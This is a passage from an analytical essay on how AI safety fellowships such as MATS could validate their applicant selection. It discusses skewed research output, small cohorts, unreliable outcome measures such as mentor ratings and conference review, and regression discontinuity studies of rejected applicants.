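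Researchers still disagree about how unequal research output is. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance generally follows a power law, in which extreme performers are far more common than under a bell curve. Their largest study counted papers by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields between 2000 and 2009. In agriculture, 460 of the 25,006 researchers had ten or more papers, whereas a bell curve predicted about 35.

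It was easy to fit these data better than a bell curve does. Agricultural researchers in the sample averaged 1.91 papers, with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve would give nearly a quarter of them a negative number of papers. The study also included only people with at least one paper in those journals. This removes the lower part of the distribution, and the upper part of a bell curve on its own also looks like a long, falling tail.

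Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme results might come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured performance. They set out seven conditions a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the shape of the distribution. For example, it must reflect what people do and combine many instances of it. A count of papers in five journals also depends on editors, co-authors and the length of a person's career.

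Aguinis later revised the conclusion. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven kinds of distribution across 229 samples and found that a distribution with an exponential tail, which falls faster than a pure power law, best fitted 75% of them. The difference matters a great deal for selection, because the top 10% of people produce 99.5% of the output in one of the paper's examples of a pure power law, but 33% in a simple exponential distribution.

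The agricultural data look more like the milder case. The 460 most prolific authors were 1.8% of the sample and had at least 10% of the authorships. That is very unequal, but cohort averages would still be informative at this level of concentration. The value of safety research could be more concentrated than the number of papers, since one idea may matter more than a hundred competent studies. None of these data measure that value. A programme that expects its value to come from rare successes should therefore not change its selection method on the basis of average ratings alone.

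### Why waiting for more cohorts helps less than it seems

With 60 usable records per cohort, a programme would need nine cohorts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12. By then, data from the early cohorts may be of little use for understanding its current applicants or tests.

MATS's applicants have changed in background as well as number. According to MATS, the share with doctorates rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, then fell to 8% in the tenth, though its written summary describes a slow, modest decline. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because the listed education levels add up to only 75% for the tenth cohort, compared with almost 100% before. If the change is real, a test that worked among earlier applicants may work differently among newer ones.

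The predictors change as well. MATS added human review scores in the eighth cohort, replaced its coding test in the tenth and handed much of the scoring to language models. Outcomes also take time to appear. MATS's publication records include 42 fellows from the sixth cohort, 26 of whom had published something, and 87 from the ninth, of whom only about 12 had published after roughly six months. By the time a programme has enough outcomes to validate a test, it may have stopped using that test, and it may have no outcomes yet for the one it uses now.

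A predictor can also lose its value even when its scoring stays the same. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this on Freelancer.com, where people write short proposals to win coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18. Among 8,185 people hired before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Among 1,659 people hired after AI writing tools had spread, the estimated increase was zero, and the interval excluded anything above about 0.5 percentage points.

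The reason seems to be that tailoring had been a sign of effort. Before language models, people who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, but among users of the platform's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer produced less tailored proposals. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge it from the text.

Galdin and Silbert point out that they observed results only for people who were hired, which probably made tailoring look less useful than it was. This is unlikely to explain the drop, because employers relied on tailoring less in the later period, so the distortion should have shrunk. Applying the finding to fellowships is a bigger difficulty. Most of the freelancers spent under two minutes on a proposal, whereas fellowship applicants submit a record of past work, which is harder to invent with AI.

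*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same platform, so it is not fully independent evidence. After Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. People who had written less tailored letters gained most from the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Employers turned to reputation scores based on past jobs, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Fellowships that look for people without a track record would give up part of their purpose if they made the same substitution.

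Supervised tests are an alternative. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can show ability through written work, which AI helps them produce, or through harder evidence such as a supervised work trial. The model assumes that stronger applicants have a greater advantage in the trial than in written work, so they use the trial first to set themselves apart. The result is theoretical and depends on that assumption, but it fits the problem programmes face. MATS already has a "Cheated" label for people who misuse AI on its research-taste test. It also found that applications with more AI-written text were already doing worse in selection, and recommended a more explicit policy.

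Fellows' work is also changing. AI systems now do a growing share of the coding and experiments in AI research, so a skill that distinguished good fellows in 2024 may matter less by the time its correlation with later success is known. Older results still deserve some weight, but a programme that pools all its cohorts equally is assuming that the work has stayed the same.

### Partial cures

Programmes could get larger samples sooner by pooling their results. If ten programmes each had 60 fellows, the average correlation would be accurate to within about 0.08. Calculating the correlation separately in each programme and then averaging would avoid confusing differences between fellows with differences in how programmes give ratings. The programmes would also need to use similar tests and outcome measures. If a test works better in some programmes than others, the average would be a less reliable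 guide to any one of them.

Pooling cohorts reduces sampling error but does not remove the effects of selection. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues examined American programmes that train doctors as researchers, using records on 4,659 alumni nationally and 593 graduates of two universities. None of the applicant metrics they studied, alone or together, predicted performance in the programme or later research effort, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. A null result in a sample that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But everyone in the sample had been admitted, and if programmes accepted low scores on one metric from applicants with other strengths, that could have hidden a useful predictor.

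A programme can also combine its own result with what it already had reason to believe. *Bayesian shrinkage* pulls a noisy estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulls harder when the sample is small. If the prior has a standard deviation of τ and the new estimate has a standard error of s, the weight on the new estimate is

τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose that research on hiring leads a programme to expect a correlation of 0.15 among its fellows, give or take 0.10. It then observes 0.40 among 60 people, with a standard error of 0.13. The new result gets a weight of 36%, and the combined estimate is about 0.24, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.39. If the programme had observed −0.10 instead, the combined estimate would be 0.06. Combining the estimates this way makes the programme less likely to adopt or abandon a test because of one lucky or unlucky cohort. The method depends on a sound prior, which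 the programme should write down before it looks at the results.

A programme that wants to show that a test is useless needs an *equivalence test*, because an ordinary null result becomes easier to get as the sample shrinks. The programme chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, say 0.20, and concludes that there is no important relationship only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. If the true correlation is zero, an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion requires about 210 people, or about 850 if the limits are ±0.10.

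In deciding whether to keep a selection test, usually only the upper limit of the interval for its correlation matters, because a negative correlation is no reason to keep a test. The upper limit of the 90% interval is about 0.19 for the combined Yale cohorts and about 0.22 for MATS's composite and the outside engineering test. Neither limit excludes a modest but useful correlation of 0.15. For the MATS coding test, across three cohorts, the limit is about 0.03, which excludes a correlation that large among fellows but not in the applicant pool.

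## The lack of an agreed measure of research quality

Range restriction, missing outcomes and small cohorts would be easier to deal with if programmes knew what to count as success. A safety fellowship aims to select people whose research will make AI safer, but no record measures this directly. Staff have to use substitutes, such as a mentor's rating or a published paper, and a test that predicts one of these may not predict another.

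Psychologists call this the *criterion problem*, because they call an outcome measure a "criterion". *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) traces its history back to 1917. In 1949 Robert Thorndike, who had analysed the Army Air Forces experiment, described an "ultimate criterion", meaning "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) adds that any available measure only approximates it. For a safety fellowship, the ultimate criterion might be how much each person reduces the risk from AI over a whole career, which nobody can observe.

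### How a measure can fail

A measure can be *unreliable*, so that a second rater or a second attempt gives a different result. It can also be *deficient*, leaving out part of what matters, or *contaminated* by things that do not matter. The National Research Council's example is grades in military training, which came mostly from written tests. The grades were deficient if they ignored skill in handling equipment, and contaminated if they depended more on verbal ability than the job did.

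An unreliable measure of research quality usually makes a predictor look weaker than it is, but a measure contaminated by an irrelevant factor can make the predictor look stronger if that factor also affects the predictor. For example, if polished writing raises both application scores and the grades on fellows' research plans, the two will correlate even if neither has much to do with research ability.

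The choice of measure matters even for jobs much easier to define than research. In hands-on tests of Marine riflemen, a general aptitude score correlated at 0.51 with land navigation and at 0.13 with live rifle fire. The firing test was less reliable, but that explains little of the difference. Validating the aptitude score against either task alone would have given a misleading idea of its value.

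### The candidates

Fellowships have several possible outcome measures, and the ones that arrive soonest are furthest from the ultimate criterion.

| Outcome measure | When it is available | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for a research plan | During the programme | Judges a proposal before there are results |
| Mentor's rating | End of the programme | One person's opinion, often of someone they chose |
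| Job in the field | Within about two years | Too many alumni have one for it to separate them |
| Publication | Six months to two years or more | Depends on elapsed time and on what counts |
| Citations | Several years | Miss influence on companies and policy |
| Later expert judgement | Several years | Experts disagree with one another |

Publication records are misleading when some cohorts have had longer to publish than others. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives this as the main reason far fewer fellows had published from the ninth cohort than from the sixth. Counting only what each fellow published within 18 months of finishing would make the cohorts comparable, but the programme would have to wait 18 months after each cohort finished to get its result.

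A publication count also partly measures how much help someone received after admission. In the same data, MATS splits each of its fifth to eighth cohorts into two groups (6.0 and 6.1, for example). The second group apparently consists of people who stayed on for an extension, and it has the higher publication rate in all four cohorts (94% against 62% in the sixth). Extra months of support help people finish papers, but programmes presumably also give extensions to the fellows who are doing best.

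Results also depend on what counts as a publication. In the 2024 alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which 45% had written. A programme that counted only conference and journal papers would report a lower rate, and might find that different application scores predicted publication.

Employment in the field has a different weakness as a measure: it varies little among respondents. In MATS's 2025 survey, the share who reported working at an AI safety organisation ranged from 83% to 100% across groups, although the accompanying summary says 50–80% or more. Overall, about 95% of the 106 respondents reported such work. With so few exceptions, even a normally distributed score that ranked everyone in such a job above everyone else would correlate with employment at only about 0.47. Participation was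 also voluntary, so the survey probably missed many of the people who left the field.

The definition of a safety job is also unclear in some cases. When MATS asked alumni about their current work in 2024, three who had completed the programme chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two of them were doing pretraining work at Anthropic, and one of those two was also doing alignment research. Some evaluators would count any job at a company that does safety research as a success, while others would count work that makes models more capable as a failure.

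### Whether the measures agree

If several imperfect measures agreed closely, the choice between them would matter less. MATS compared two of its own. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* correlates those grades with mentors' ratings and with later publications:

| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor rating | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and number of publications |
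|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Eighth | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ninth | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlations with publications average about zero, although MATS describes them as "generally positive" in its summary. The correlation with mentor ratings is about 0.13 when the three cohorts are combined, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. MATS noted that this correlation fell from cohort to cohort, but with 72 to 98 fellows in each, a fall of this size could easily be due to chance.

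MATS concluded that mentor ratings remain the cleaner measure of whether a fellow did well, and it may be right, since mentors see months of work while reviewers see one document. But a low correlation between two measures cannot show which is less accurate. Reviewers of the ninth cohort's plans may have been judging how much the research would reduce risk, which MATS suggests is separate from how well a fellow carries it out.

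A course run by BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety online, shows how the choice of measure can change the verdict on a selection process. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared participants whose applications had earned a "strong yes" with everyone else on the course:

| Outcome | "Strong yes" applicants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
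| Recommended by the facilitator of their discussion group | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with three outcomes, the chance of at least one such result would be about 14% even if the application rating predicted nothing. The comparison also included only admitted applicants, so selection could have hidden a real relationship. Jones offered another explanation, based on interviews with participants. The strongest applicants were often keener, but many were also busier, and some had senior jobs in which they were already doing the kind of work the project was meant to encourage.

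If that is right, the project measure is deficient in a way that penalises experienced people. PhD students submitted high-quality projects at a rate of 27%, compared with 6% for postdocs and professors. Jones planned to start prioritising PhD students. This makes sense if the course exists to produce projects, but a professor who skips the project might still contribute more to the field.

Jones's analysis also contains an example of contamination. Jones counted people as strong participants if they had a "strong yes" application, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of strong participants, which Jones took as a sign that the application process had some predictive power. Unless Jones used a different definition for this comparison, the result is partly circular, because a "strong yes" application was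 enough to make someone a strong participant. Jones did notice a similar problem with the finding that strong participants wrote clearly in their applications, since clear communication was also a criterion for judging projects.

### Halo or general ability

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. These ratings tend to move together, so they provide fewer than four independent outcome measures. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variance. That combination weighted the four ratings roughly equally and accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variance in the sixth to ninth cohorts, respectively.

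MATS concluded that mentors largely rate a single quality and that the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression of a fellow affects every specific judgement, is real. But the analysis cannot distinguish a halo effect from real general ability. Talented, hard-working people may be better on all four dimensions, and a project that happens to go well gives a fellow more chances to show each of them.

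The first component's 60–69% share of the variance is also less extreme than it looks. It would be 25% even if the four ratings were unrelated, and 60–69% corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings. A second component accounts for another 21–23%, though MATS's summary gives 10–15%. Predicting the average rating is therefore different from predicting each dimension, although MATS claims the two are essentially the same. Scores on its coding test, for example, were almost uncorrelated with ratings for research execution but negatively correlated with ratings for mission alignment.

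Research on ordinary jobs suggests that both explanations are partly true. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and still found a general factor after allowing for halo and three other sources of error. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones also concluded that halo alone could not explain this factor, but reported no consensus on where it comes from. However, *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a study by Scullen and colleagues in which the person being rated accounted for only 21–25% of the variance in performance ratings.

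A programme could have two mentors rate the same fellows independently to test whether the overlap between ratings of skill and mission alignment comes from the fellows or from the mentor's own judgement. Suppose that one mentor's ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.5. If that mentor's ratings of skill correlate at 0.4 with the second mentor's ratings of mission alignment, most of the overlap comes from something both mentors can see in the fellows. If that correlation is only 0.1, most of the overlap comes from the first mentor's own judgement. MATS may already have some suitable data, because a few fellows had more than one evaluation, but it averaged these before the analysis.

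### How well experts agree about research

Mentors have worked with the people they judge, and often chose them. Independent experts could judge the research itself, and machine-learning conferences have tested how much such experts agree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees that did not know each other's decisions.

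| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | about 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees disagreed on fewer papers than the 35% expected from random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate. But they agreed least about which papers were best. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, with only three in common. This is a problem for a fellowship that hopes to identify a few outstanding researchers. Even co-authors ranking papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time.

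Each committee's score was an average of several reviews, so individual reviewers agree less than these correlations suggest. If single ratings have a reliability of ρ, the average of k independent ratings has a reliability of

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 was opinion that other reviewers did not share. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But their estimate implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two single reviews, and therefore about 0.75 between averages of three. The observed 0.55 implies that a single reviewer's reliability was nearer 0.3, and the 2021 experiment gives about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a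 paper and adjust their scores, which makes them agree with each other more than with outsiders.

Nobody has repeated the experiment on this scale since 2021, but two papers have estimated the same kind of disagreement from public review scores at ICLR, another leading conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

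Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled scores from before discussion and estimated that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They estimate that repeating the 2027 process with new reviewers would return 47% of the accepted papers, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random. A paper in the top tenth would face a one-in-four risk of rejection, up from about one in eight in 2023. Most of the deterioration in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. These results do not necessarily conflict with Huang's on the trend, because Huang used final scores, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend.

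Two years after a programme, a fellow may have only one or two papers, so the number accepted at top conferences depends a good deal on luck. Cortes and Lawrence warned against judging early-career researchers by such counts for this reason.

Citations do not settle which reviewers were right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, review scores had almost no correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones. Range restriction probably explains part of the difference, because accepted papers all had high scores. A rough calculation suggests that a relationship producing 0.22 among the rejected papers would produce about 0.15 among the accepted ones. That is still two standard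 errors above 0.05, so their conclusion may be partly right.

### Judging value in AI safety

Conference reviewers mostly ask whether a paper is sound, new and interesting. A safety funder also wants to know how much the work helps, and judgements of that vary far more. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare the value of 15 research documents, two at a time. They broadly agreed on the order but not on how much more valuable one document was than another. For one participant, the most valuable document was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while for another the ratio was in the trillions. One participant's answers implied that a document was worth 400 times as much as another, but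 the same participant put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly.

The documents were deliberately very different, and participants spent only an hour or two on the task. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, then tried something closer to a funder's problem. Six researchers first used two different methods to estimate the value of nine grants about four years after the grants were made. In many cases, the same person's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's estimates were much closer, although for one grant, one person's interval ran from 48 to 90 and another's from −16 to 54.

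Sempere treated the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggested checking it against a separate group. The NeurIPS results support that caution. In 2021, discussion within each committee raised the correlation between the two committees only from 0.575 to 0.586.

Judging people is no easier. In 2023 LawrenceC, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that newcomers take rejection too seriously. An appendix quotes an anonymous senior researcher who had listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now. On a 10-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

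The researcher described these first impressions as calibrated but noisy. An average change near zero shows only that they were not too high or too low overall. How well they predicted the later ratings depends on how widely the ratings varied, which the post does not report, though most were between 5 and 8. The correlation between the early and later ratings would be about 0.58 if the standard deviation was 1.5 at both times, but only about 0.06 if it was 1.0. The true correlation may be lower than either estimate, because the researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, already knowing how people had turned out.

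Disagreement over research agendas makes it harder to agree on a measure of research quality in AI safety than in most fields. Experts in other fields may dispute how valuable a piece of work is, but they rarely think that doing it well causes harm. Sempere's participants disagreed about whether some of the grants had negative value. A technique that helps people understand or control a model might also help a company build a more powerful one, so two experts can agree on every technical detail and still disagree about whether the research was worth doing.

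Suppose a selection score correlates with research skill at 0.4, and half of a cohort works on an agenda that one expert considers useful and another considers harmful. For the first expert, the score correlates with the value of the research at 0.4 across the cohort. The second thinks more skilful work on that agenda does more harm, so for them the correlation is −0.4 in that half and about zero across the whole cohort. A larger panel would give a more stable average of these opinions, but the average would depend on who was on the panel. Mentors' ratings largely avoid the dispute because mentors usually supervise work on agendas they believe in. The ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of how well a fellow did the work, but a poor measure of whether it was worth doing.

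### What an unreliable measure does to a correlation

Random error in the outcome measure lowers its correlation with any predictor, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Error in a measure of research quality adds variation that no predictor can account for. This makes the observed correlation weaker than the true correlation, which a programme would find with a perfectly reliable measure. If a measure has a reliability of 0.5, half of its variance is error, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.35.

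A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a single supervisor's rating. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports that earlier meta-analyses found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors rating the same worker. Its own estimates were 0.61 for ratings collected for research and 0.45 for ratings that employers used in decisions such as promotion. A mentor's rating that affects a fellow's future funding or references is probably closer to the second case.

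Range restriction reduces the correlation further. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.50 across the applicant pool and a programme that admits the top 8% by score.

| Reliability of the outcome measure | Correlation in the applicant pool | Correlation among those admitted | Fellows needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 205 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 355 |
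| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 750 |

With a reliability of 0.5, an excellent selection score would show a correlation of only about 0.15 among fellows, and a programme would need about 355 fellows to detect it. That would take three cohorts the size of MATS's largest, with a usable rating for nearly every fellow. The last row shows roughly what a programme could expect if one conference reviewer judged one paper by each fellow.

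Analysts can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, but psychologists dispute the reliability figure. Some critics of the 0.52 estimate have proposed 0.80 instead. An observed correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.21 with a reliability of 0.52 and 0.17 with a reliability of 0.80. Fellowships would have to use one of these figures from ordinary workplaces or measure their own.

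Correcting for unreliability also does not fix the other two faults. The correction estimates how well a score would predict the average opinion of a great many similar raters, who might all overlook the same thing. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

Unreliability also does not seem to explain why MATS's measures disagree. When both measures contain error, the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If research-plan grades and mentor ratings each had a reliability of 0.5, their combined correlation of 0.13 would become 0.26, so the two would still be measuring mostly different things.

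### Building better outcome measures

Adding raters is the most direct way to improve reliability. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, which would cut the number of fellows needed in the example from 355 to about 220. If three people each spent three hours on the work of every fellow in a cohort of 120, the rating would take 1,080 hours, or about half a working year for one person. That is modest compared with the work of running a fellowship. A programme that could not spare the time could have a second person rate a random third of its fellows, which would at least show how reliable its ratings are.

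The raters should not know a fellow's application scores, for the same reason the Army Air Forces kept test results from flying instructors. They should also record their ratings before discussing them, so that the programme can measure how closely they agree. Hiding the fellow's identity would help too, although in a small field raters will often recognise the work.

In AI safety, raters should give separate marks for how well a fellow did the research and how much the agenda matters. Cortes and Lawrence proposed a similar division for conference reviews, with separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality. If the panel includes both supporters and sceptics of the agenda, the programme can check whether its selection score predicts skill that both groups recognise or only work that one group values. A rater's judgement on one mark may still influence the other (the halo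 effect), but the programme can check for this if it uses several raters.

A programme should choose its measures before it sees any results, including which publications count and how long after the fellowship it will track outcomes. Otherwise it can try several definitions and report the one that makes its selection look best.

A validation study should report results for more than one measure. A test that predicts mentors' ratings, blind ratings and publications about equally well has stronger support than one that predicts only mentors' ratings, because a fault in one measure is unlikely to affect all three in the same way. When the results differ, as they did at BlueDot, publishing each correlation with its interval is more useful than averaging the measures into an index. Staff at another programme may care about a different outcome, and they could not tell from an index whether the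 test predicts it.

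## Following up rejected applicants

A fellowship that turns away 2,000 people can find out what many of them did next, because their later jobs and papers are often public. No programme in Thomas-Walters's audit had published such a follow-up. Together with the application scores, these records would allow three comparisons, which answer different questions:

| Comparison | What it estimates | Main weakness |
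|---|---|---|
| High-scoring and low-scoring rejected applicants | Whether the score predicts later work | Covers only how people do without the programme |
| People just above and just below the admission line | The programme effect for people near the line | Few people are near the line |
| Everyone admitted and everyone rejected | The programme effect plus the advantage from selection | Cannot separate the two |

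The last comparison is the easiest to make and the least useful.

### Testing the score on people who never attended

Rejected applicants are better than fellows for testing a score, because their scores vary much more. If a programme admits the top 8%, the standard deviation of scores among the other 92% is about 86% of that in the full pool. A correlation of 0.30 in the full pool then appears as 0.26 among the rejected and 0.12 among the admitted. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a programme needs about 110 rejected applicants or about 540 fellows. If the outcome is yes-or-no, such as a job in the field that 30% of people get, it needs about 200 rejected applicants, which a single programme could still follow up.

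Compensatory selection also distorts the correlation between test scores and performance less among rejected applicants than among admitted ones. In the earlier worked example, the correlation for a useful test was 0.30 in the whole pool, −0.06 among those admitted and 0.22 among those rejected. Rejected applicants who scored high on the test tend to have weaknesses elsewhere, or they would have been admitted, but the programme rejects so many people that the distortion is small.

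A score may predict rejected applicants' later success without measuring their research ability. Employers may look for the same things as the fellowship, so a score that rewards a famous university could predict who gets jobs but not who does good research. High scorers are also more likely to get into another fellowship, which may then help their careers. Blind ratings of applicants' later papers would deal with the first problem, and a record of who attended other programmes would help with the second.

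### How to trace people

When the programme makes its decisions, staff should save every score and its components, the stage each applicant reached, the admission line and any exceptions to it. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) evaluated awards from the UK's Medical Research Council but could not compare applicants on either side of the funding line, because the council's data on scores were incomplete. It had to adjust instead for recorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, which works only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the funding decision and the outcome.

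Staff should then define the outcomes before anyone looks them up. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publication as a secondary one. Follow-up should start at the decision for both groups, since rejected applicants have no end-of-programme date. Staff should also decide whether a funded extension of the fellowship counts as a job, because only admitted people can get one. Publishing a dated copy of the definitions and planned analysis would make them harder to change later.

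At 18 months, researchers search the same public sources in the same way for everyone. Stavropoulou and Viney took grant and publication records from Dimensions, a research database, and checked LinkedIn, Google and personal websites by hand. If tracing one person takes 15 minutes, tracing 2,000 would take 500 hours. A programme could trace all of its near misses and a random 300 of the others, which would take less than 100 hours.

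Whoever judges the outcomes should not know which applicants were accepted. LinkedIn profiles make this difficult because alumni list the fellowship there. One person can copy out each applicant's jobs and papers, with their dates, and leave out any mention of the fellowship. A second person can then decide which jobs and papers count as AI safety work.

Some people will be impossible to find, and how the programme counts them can change the result. Suppose 40 of 100 near misses work in the field. The researchers find 36 of those 40 but only 44 of the other 60, whose jobs are less visible. Dropping the 20 missing people gives a success rate of 45%, and counting them as failures gives 36%. With those 20 missing, the researchers can only say that the rate is between 36% and 56%. Using the alumni mailing list to find fellows would further bias the comparison, because the programme has no equivalent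 list for the people it rejected.

Applicants gave their information so that the programme could decide whether to admit them, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a programme therefore needs either fresh consent or a documented "legitimate interests" assessment, which under European and British data protection law weighs the organisation's reasons for using the data against the person's interests. The analysis should replace names with codes and should not report on any individual. If the programme asked for consent years later, applicants whose careers had gone well would probably be more likely to reply than others, so a consent box on the application form is better for future rounds.

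Stavropoulou and Viney had approval from a university ethics committee but did not need individual consent, because the funder's existing terms covered the data. A programme without such terms may need consent from each applicant. Chris Clay, who compiled *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, decides case by case who may see the profiles because they contain personal information.

### Regression discontinuity

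*Regression discontinuity* estimates a programme effect by exploiting the fact that a tiny difference in score can decide whether someone gets in. If the line is at 70 points, an applicant with 71 gets a place and one with 69 does not, although a different reviewer might easily have reversed their scores. The analysis has five steps:

1. Subtract the admission line from each score, so that the line is at zero.
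2. Check that the chance of admission jumps at zero.
3. Choose a band of scores around zero. Within it, fit one line relating the outcome to the score for people above zero and another for people below.
4. Extend both lines to zero and measure the gap between them.
5. Divide that gap by the jump in the chance of admission.

As a formula,

effect at the line = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the outcomes that the two fitted lines predict at zero, from above and from below. P₊ and P₋ are the shares of people admitted just above and just below zero. If the score alone decides admission, P₊ − P₋ is 1 and the design is *sharp*. If the score only changes the chance of admission, the design is *fuzzy*. For example, suppose the predicted success rate is 50% from above and 38% from below, and the programme admits 80% of people just above zero and 20% just below. The effect is 12/60, or 20 percentage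 points, for people whose admission depended on which side of zero they fell.

The method assumes that people just above and just below the line are alike in every other way. This assumption fails if staff know where the line is and raise a favourite's mark from 69 to 71. Warning signs include an unusual number of people just above the line and a sudden difference at the line in earlier publications or education. A fuzzy design also requires that crossing the line affects people only by changing their chance of admission. A programme breaks this requirement if it refers applicants who narrowly miss the line to other employers, because those applicants then benefit from being just below it.

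The result applies only to applicants near the cutoff. A wider band includes more applicants, but makes the result depend more on whether the fitted lines have the right shape. The method also cannot show that the score picks the right people. It would work with a worthless score, because applicants on either side of the cutoff would then be even more alike.

### What happened to near misses for research grants

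Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this approach on a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs about €250,000 each. Every winner had a higher evaluation score than every loser, so the design was sharp. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
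|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the winners had accumulated about €180,000 more in later grants, not counting the original award. But publications, citations and a combined index of the two showed no jump at the line. Early success seems to have brought further success without a measurable improvement in research, a pattern sociologists call the *Matthew effect*.

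Roughly half of the gap in mid-career grants between earlier winners and losers arose because losers applied less often. Among those who applied, about 44% of earlier winners and 25% of earlier losers succeeded. If winners had applied only as often as losers and still succeeded 44% of the time, about 18% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 26%.

The same pattern could occur in a safety fellowship. If employers treat a place on the programme as a mark of quality, fellows could get more jobs than near misses without having become better researchers. A study would then find a large programme effect if it counted only jobs, but might find none if it counted only papers.

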